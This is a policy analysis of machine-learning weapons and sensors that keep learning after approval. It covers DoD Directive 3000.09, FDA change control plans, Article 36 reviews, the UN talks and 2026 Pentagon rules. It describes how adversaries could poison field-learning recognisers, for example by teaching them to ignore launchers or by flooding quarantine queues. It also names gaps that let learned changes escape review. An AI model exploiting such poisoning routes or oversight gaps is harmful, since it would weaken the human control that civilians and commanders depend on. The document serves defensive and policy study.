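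The paper also gives overall accuracies of 92.3% for the simpler attack and 86.2% for the harder one, but software that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%, because 92% of the rounds were clean. The figures imply that in 100 rounds, the software would catch about 6 of the 8 simpler attacks and reject about 6 clean rounds. With the harder attack, it would catch about 5 and reject about 11 clean rounds. If only one round in 1,000 were poisoned, the software would raise about 80 false alarms for every attack it caught, even with the simpler attack.

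With each false alarm, the system discards genuine experience, and the losses are probably not random. The rounds that change a network most probably involve new seabeds, new equipment or new tactics, which are the reason for learning in the field. Pawlak and colleagues point out that a model can't be poisoned if it can't change. Any filter that rejects unusual-looking data moves a learning system towards that state.

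Stronger protection for old skills does not resolve the conflict either, so methods that prevent forgetting are not a substitute for security. When Pawlak and colleagues increased the penalty that preserves earlier learning from 1 to 10, the relative damage to later rounds fell from 12.6% to 7.4%, but the damage to earlier rounds rose from 3.1% to 7.1%.

Quarantine keeps suspicious data out of training but saves it for a person to examine. The joint guidance advises organisations not to store suspicious data. That makes sense for a purchased dataset, which the buyer can replace, but a fielded system that followed this advice would delete its only pictures of a new mine. Quarantine does require analysts to examine the saved data, and an opponent could flood it with odd but harmless objects so that they either fall behind or start approving entries without looking.

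Analysts can save effort by checking some lessons more strictly than others, with the same asymmetry as the limits on on-board learning. A quick check is enough for a lesson that makes a mine recogniser flag more objects. Before accepting a lesson that a shape is harmless, analysts should wait for inspections in several places, and preferably for someone to examine the object closely enough to rule out a decoy. For software that proposes targets, lessons that add new kinds of target need the stricter check. An opponent could exploit the quick check in either case, by making a mine recogniser flag so many rocks that the survey falls behind schedule, or by teaching a targeting system to overlook real launchers.

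## Deciding who must review and approve a change

An analyst who checks a lesson decides whether a system should learn it. Somebody also has to decide whether the resulting system is still the one officials approved or a different one that needs new approval. They can't rely on the product's name to decide this, because a drone can keep its name while learning to attack a new kind of vehicle.

| Approach | What happens when the system changes | Where it works | Main weakness |
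|---|---|---|---|
| Review every change | Officials approve each version before anyone uses it | Retraining every few weeks | It rules out learning during a mission |
| Review changes beyond a boundary | Engineers release small changes themselves, and officials review larger ones | Systems whose targets and conditions are easy to list | Many small changes can add up to a large one |
| Approve the learning process in advance | Engineers or software make any change that the approval covers | Learning within limits that someone can measure | Officials may not foresee what the system will learn |

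Reviewing every change is practical only if a review takes much less time than the interval between updates. A ten-day review would add about 1.4 weeks to L in the earlier update formula, so a model that loses one point a week would lose another 1.4 points on average. With daily updates, ten versions would be waiting for review at any time. Reviewing each version would be impossible for the sonar recogniser that retrains every ten pictures.

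A boundary is useful only if someone can tell when the system has crossed it. Engineers can easily check a list of permitted target types, but they need a detector for unfamiliar inputs to enforce a limit such as "similar terrain". They also have to compare each version with the approved one rather than the previous one, because 20 minor updates could turn a tank recogniser into one that proposes any tracked vehicle as a target.

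A software setting can determine whether a human must approve a change. The US Navy's carrier-deck framework has a setting that turns off this requirement, so whoever controls the setting also controls the approval policy.

### A civilian model of advance approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already approves some software changes in advance. Under a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

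1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on scans from new makes of scanner. An update may go out only if it misses at most 5% of bleeds overall and at most 8% on any one make. If a retrained model misses 4% overall but 11% on one make, the company has to keep the old version. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it must submit a new application, however accurate the new model is.

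A navy could write a similar plan for a mine recogniser. The plan might allow retraining on data from new seabeds for types of mine already on an approved list, with a pass mark for each type. The FDA's guidance also allows plans for updates that the software makes automatically, so this approach could in principle extend to on-board learning.

The comparison has limits. Unlike an adversary, bleeding does not change its appearance to evade detection, and a hospital usually finds out later whether a patient was bleeding. A plan also has to describe changes in advance, while learning in the field is most valuable when the system meets something nobody expected. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas a defence ministry often approves systems it ordered itself.

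### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

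The 2023 version added a rule that a variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval does not cover it.

The directive does not define "substantially" or "algorithms". Retraining may change a network's weights without changing any program code, so a developer could argue that the algorithm has not changed. But the weights determine which objects the weapon attacks, so a rule that excluded them would miss the most important changes.

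Many systems that learn would never reach the senior officials.

| System that learns | Does the directive apply? | Could a learned change require senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed vehicle that hunts for mines | No | No |
| Jammer that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment | Yes | No |
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Yes | No, unless it gains an autonomous mode |
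| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Drone that selects and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | Yes, if the change takes it outside its approval |

The exemption for jammers covers the systems that have the strongest reason to learn during a mission, and it is reasonable where a bad signal does little lasting harm. The exemption for drones with operators is harder to defend, because a badly retrained recogniser can show the operator the wrong targets, and the operator may have only seconds to check them. These weapons still need testing and legal review.

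Senior review, where required, is a further obstacle to on-board learning because officials must approve a new variant before it is fielded, but a weapon that learns during a mission uses each change immediately. Such a weapon could comply only if the officials had already approved a range of learned behaviour. The directive leaves room for this, since a weapon covered by an earlier approval needs no new review, but it does not explain how to describe such a range. The FDA's three-part plan would be a sensible template.

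The directive also requires "appropriate" testing of further changes after initial operational testing, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. Testers must look for new operating states and use automated tools where feasible. The service that owns the weapon must monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings require more tests. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

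Checking for new operating states may miss a learned change. Suppose a weapon has three states: searching, tracking and attacking. A retrained recogniser can leave all three unchanged and still cause the weapon to start tracking ambulances. Testers therefore also need to compare what the old and new versions select.

The service that wants the weapon first decides whether a change needs senior review. It must submit any weapon that requires approval, and it can ask a working group of officials for advice. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for more clarity about who determines that a review is necessary. It also cited a finding that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review set up in 2012. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Without public examples, developers cannot learn from past cases how large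 a change must be to count as substantial.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) did not let this waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version that replaced it drops that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. This made the deadline 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still discussing what the update should contain in late July.

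Public reporting up to 2 December 2026 shows no new text, so the version of 25 January 2023 is the one to cite. An unpublished revision is possible. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried in June. Anyone preparing an approval should ask the Pentagon's policy office which text applies.

Congress may also write the existing review process into law, and the Pentagon could not then remove it by rewriting its own directive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that would do this, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on 10 June. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a weapon that learns,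 those records would have to identify the exact version running at the time.

The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would pass Congress. Its prospects may have improved since, because Senator Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the bill on which the text is largely based, is in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

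A revised directive may also have to account for the Autonomous Warfare Command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans to create with "service-like authorities". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The current directive requires the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. If the new command develops weapons itself, the directive should require it to do the same.

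### Whether testing every change rules out machine learning

Jason Nunes, a US Army captain writing in a personal capacity, argues in AFCEA's *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning* that Directive 3000.09 cancels the benefit of machine learning. He writes that learning improves software through many small modifications, and that the directive requires extensive testing after each one. He proposes removing the testing requirement so that software can improve faster and programmers can do other work. He expects little danger because the United States requires a human to order any use of physical force.

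His argument is strong for on-board learning, since no test team could examine every version that a vehicle produces during a mission. It is weaker for scheduled retraining, where automated tests may take only hours. It also applies better to the 2012 text, which required a regression test after any further change, than to the 2023 text, which calls for "appropriate" testing. Even the 2012 requirement was about checking critical safety features rather than repeating every test.

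The safeguard Nunes relies on is also weaker than he suggests. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to order each attack. It also sets out how a weapon that selects its own targets can be approved. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, which the directive does not guarantee.

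A reader who had worked at the US Air Force's operational test centre replied to Nunes with two examples. The American Mark 14 torpedo failed repeatedly in the Second World War, letting many Japanese ships escape, and Boeing did not think its 737 Max airliner's software needed more testing. Neither case involved machine learning, but both show that an untested weapon or control system can fail in ways its makers did not expect.

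As Nunes points out, testing each learned change would prevent learning during a mission, but this does not justify dropping the tests. The team can test the learning process across many simulated lifetimes, obtain approval for a limited range of changes, and have the system stop learning when it reaches the limit of that range. If the team cannot define or enforce such a limit for a weapon, the weapon should learn only between missions, when people can test each version.

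### Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The law prohibits indiscriminate weapons, such as those that users can't direct at a specific military target. For a weapon with a recogniser, the reviewing lawyer therefore depends on test evidence about how well the recogniser distinguishes tanks from buses.

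Learning after the review can make that evidence outdated. Suppose lawyers approve a weapon based on tests in which it misidentified one bus in 1,000 as a military vehicle. If the rate rises to one in 20 after a month of learning on a front with no civilian traffic, the lawyers' conclusion may no longer hold, although no one has adopted a new weapon. Article 36 doesn't specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new.

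In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it. That advice is easy to follow when engineers release a new version, but harder to apply when a weapon modifies itself, because nobody makes a decision that would prompt a review.

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It repeated this call in November 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such a ban would probably cover a weapon that can change its targets by learning during an attack, but not one that adjusts its steering within fixed limits, because the adjustment does not affect what it attacks.

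Some legal scholars are more permissive. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful, and that the law mainly governs how people use it. The weapons law scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders want to adapt the review to the technology by continuing it throughout an autonomous weapon's life, instead of ending it when a state adopts the weapon. These positions are compatible, because a learning weapon can be lawful when it enters service and its owner may still need a continuing review to know whether it remains so.

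A continuing review needs a trigger that people can check. Lawyers could approve the weapon for specific targets and surroundings, with a maximum rate for each type of serious error. If monitoring showed that the weapon had gone outside any of these limits, it would stop learning and return to the approved version until the lawyers had examined the new one.

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons anyway. Directive 3000.09 extends them to the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The word "intended" is hard to apply to a learning system, because its developers intend it to change without intending any particular change. The safest course is to treat the decision to enable learning as the intended modification and to review the whole range of changes it permits.

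Britain has ratified the protocol and reviews new weapons under Article 36. In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence also published a wider policy, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers AI across the ministry and throughout a system's life. The policy requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for the proper use of AI, but each project still has to decide how large a learned change must be before the responsible officer is told.

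### Learning in the UN negotiations

China has proposed treating some kinds of learning as a defining characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, it listed five characteristics of such weapons: lethality, complete autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and "evolution". It described evolution as a device learning by itself through interaction with its environment and expanding its functions beyond human expectations. In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to define "unacceptable" weapons, which it distinguished from acceptable ones that remain under human control.

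China's definition includes the danger of unexpected learning, but it would restrict very little if a weapon needed all five characteristics to qualify. A drone that learned to attack buses would then fall outside the ban as long as its crew could still recall it. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so the definition would leave most learning weapons to ordinary national review.

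The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that describes the group's work in a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the result the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

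During the drafting, participants disputed the wording that matters most for learning systems. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, reported before the March session that some participants wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. A duty to keep a weapon predictable would apply throughout its service life, so it would limit later learning more directly than a single review before fielding.

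The treaty's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave governments two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. The conference agreed on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

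The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement is still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. The talks have produced no binding rule on learning after approval and are unlikely to produce one before 2028. Until then, the limits on such learning come from existing law and each country's own policy.

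### The pressure for speed

Several US rules issued in 2026 aim to put software into use faster, but they apply to different things.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires when software changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day criterion, January | Models bought from AI companies, mainly for office work, analysis and planning | Vendors should enable the Pentagon to field new models within 30 days of public release |
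| Accelerated Mission Software, September | Software across the department, including national security and business systems | A person approves AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security |
| Counter-drone memo, September | Weapons and other equipment for stopping drones | No repeat safety review unless a material change creates a new risk |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Appropriate testing, and new senior review for some variants |

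The 30-day criterion comes from Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which made it a primary test for buying models. A model that arrives this way has not learned from the unit's experience, so installing it is not continual learning, but it raises the same question of who must review and approve the change. A new model that drafts emails badly does little harm, but a weapon that used such a model would still have to meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09, which the criterion does not cancel.

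Planning software that proposes targets is the difficult case, because it may influence an attack without counting as a weapon. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was building a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that software able to select targets and direct force without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon. That would bring some planning software under Directive 3000.09, but not software that only recommends targets to an officer. A sensible policy would exclude software that recommends targets from the 30-day goal and require testing of each new model's recommendations before it is used.

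The Accelerated Mission Software instruction took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The instruction covers national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. US law counts equipment integral to a weapon as a national security system, so the instruction probably covers weapon software too.

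Its rule on human approval is aimed at AI tools that write code. If the rule also applied to weights that a system changes by learning, a person would have to approve every update to a safety-critical function, which would rule out learning such functions during a mission. The Pentagon should clarify whether it intends this. The duty to monitor an AI capability's performance during operation is easier to apply and would help a team notice when learning has gone wrong.

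The counter-drone memo, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, clearly applies to weapons. It directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to complete legal reviews within about ten days of receiving the necessary information. Officials must explain any refusal in writing, but ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. If approvals need no explanation, a busy official has a reason to approve a doubtful change. The memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise anyone to break the law.

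Whether the memo permits a new safety review after retraining depends on whether "configuration" includes a network's weights. The department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, forbids a repeat review of the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a material change creates a new risk. If the weights are included, a retrained model is a new configuration and the services may review it. If "configuration" means only the hardware and the program, they would first have to show that retraining had created a new risk, which is hard to do without the review. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November, so officials should work from that version.

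The memo lets officials give interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, which could suit learning systems well. For example, an approval that expired after 60 days or 20 updates would let a unit use an improved model quickly and require someone to review it again.

### What a commander must know about a changed system

A commander remains responsible for an attack even if the weapon has changed since training. The targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tool they use, and for following the law of war. Directive 3000.09 also requires them to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, its approval and its operators' training. They can't do this if nobody tells them the weapon has changed.

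A more sensitive recogniser can still mislead a crew that trained with the old one. Suppose the old version raised 100 alerts in an exercise, and 90 were correct. In the same exercise, the new version finds 95 real targets but also raises 65 false alerts, so only 59% of its 160 alerts are correct. A crew that still expects 90% of alerts to be correct will approve too many, which makes the human check less reliable even though the new version finds five more targets.

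The directive requires the services to review training periodically so that operators and commanders understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. If engineers update the weapon every four weeks and crews retrain every six months, some crews will be six versions behind. Retraining them for every minor update would be wasteful, so the test team should decide whether each update changes the crew's job enough to require a written notice, a short exercise or full retraining.

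A commander does not need a list of changed weights. A useful notice would answer five questions:

1. Which version is running, and which version did this crew train with?
2. What does the new version get right that the old one got wrong, and the reverse?
3. In which conditions has nobody tested it?
4. Is it still learning, and what is it unable to change?
5. How can the crew stop the learning or restore the old version, and what ability would they lose?

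For the recogniser in the example, the notice might read: "This version finds slightly more launchers than the one you trained with. Four in ten of its alerts are now false, mostly triggered by farm machinery. It has not been tested in snow. It does not learn during flight." A commander could then require a second sensor to confirm each alert, or keep using the old version in farming areas.

If a system learns during a mission, the notice will be out of date before the mission ends. The commander then has to rely on the limits set on its learning, and the crew needs a display that shows whether the system is still within them. Directive 3000.09 already requires "transparent feedback on system status", which should include whether learning is on and how much the system has changed from its approved version.

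Withholding this information also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If a retrained weapon strikes a civilian bus, a commander who was never told about the retraining may have a good defence, and the engineers can point out that they did not order the attack. A signed record of who approved the change, what they knew about it and what they told the unit would make it possible to trace the failure to a decision.
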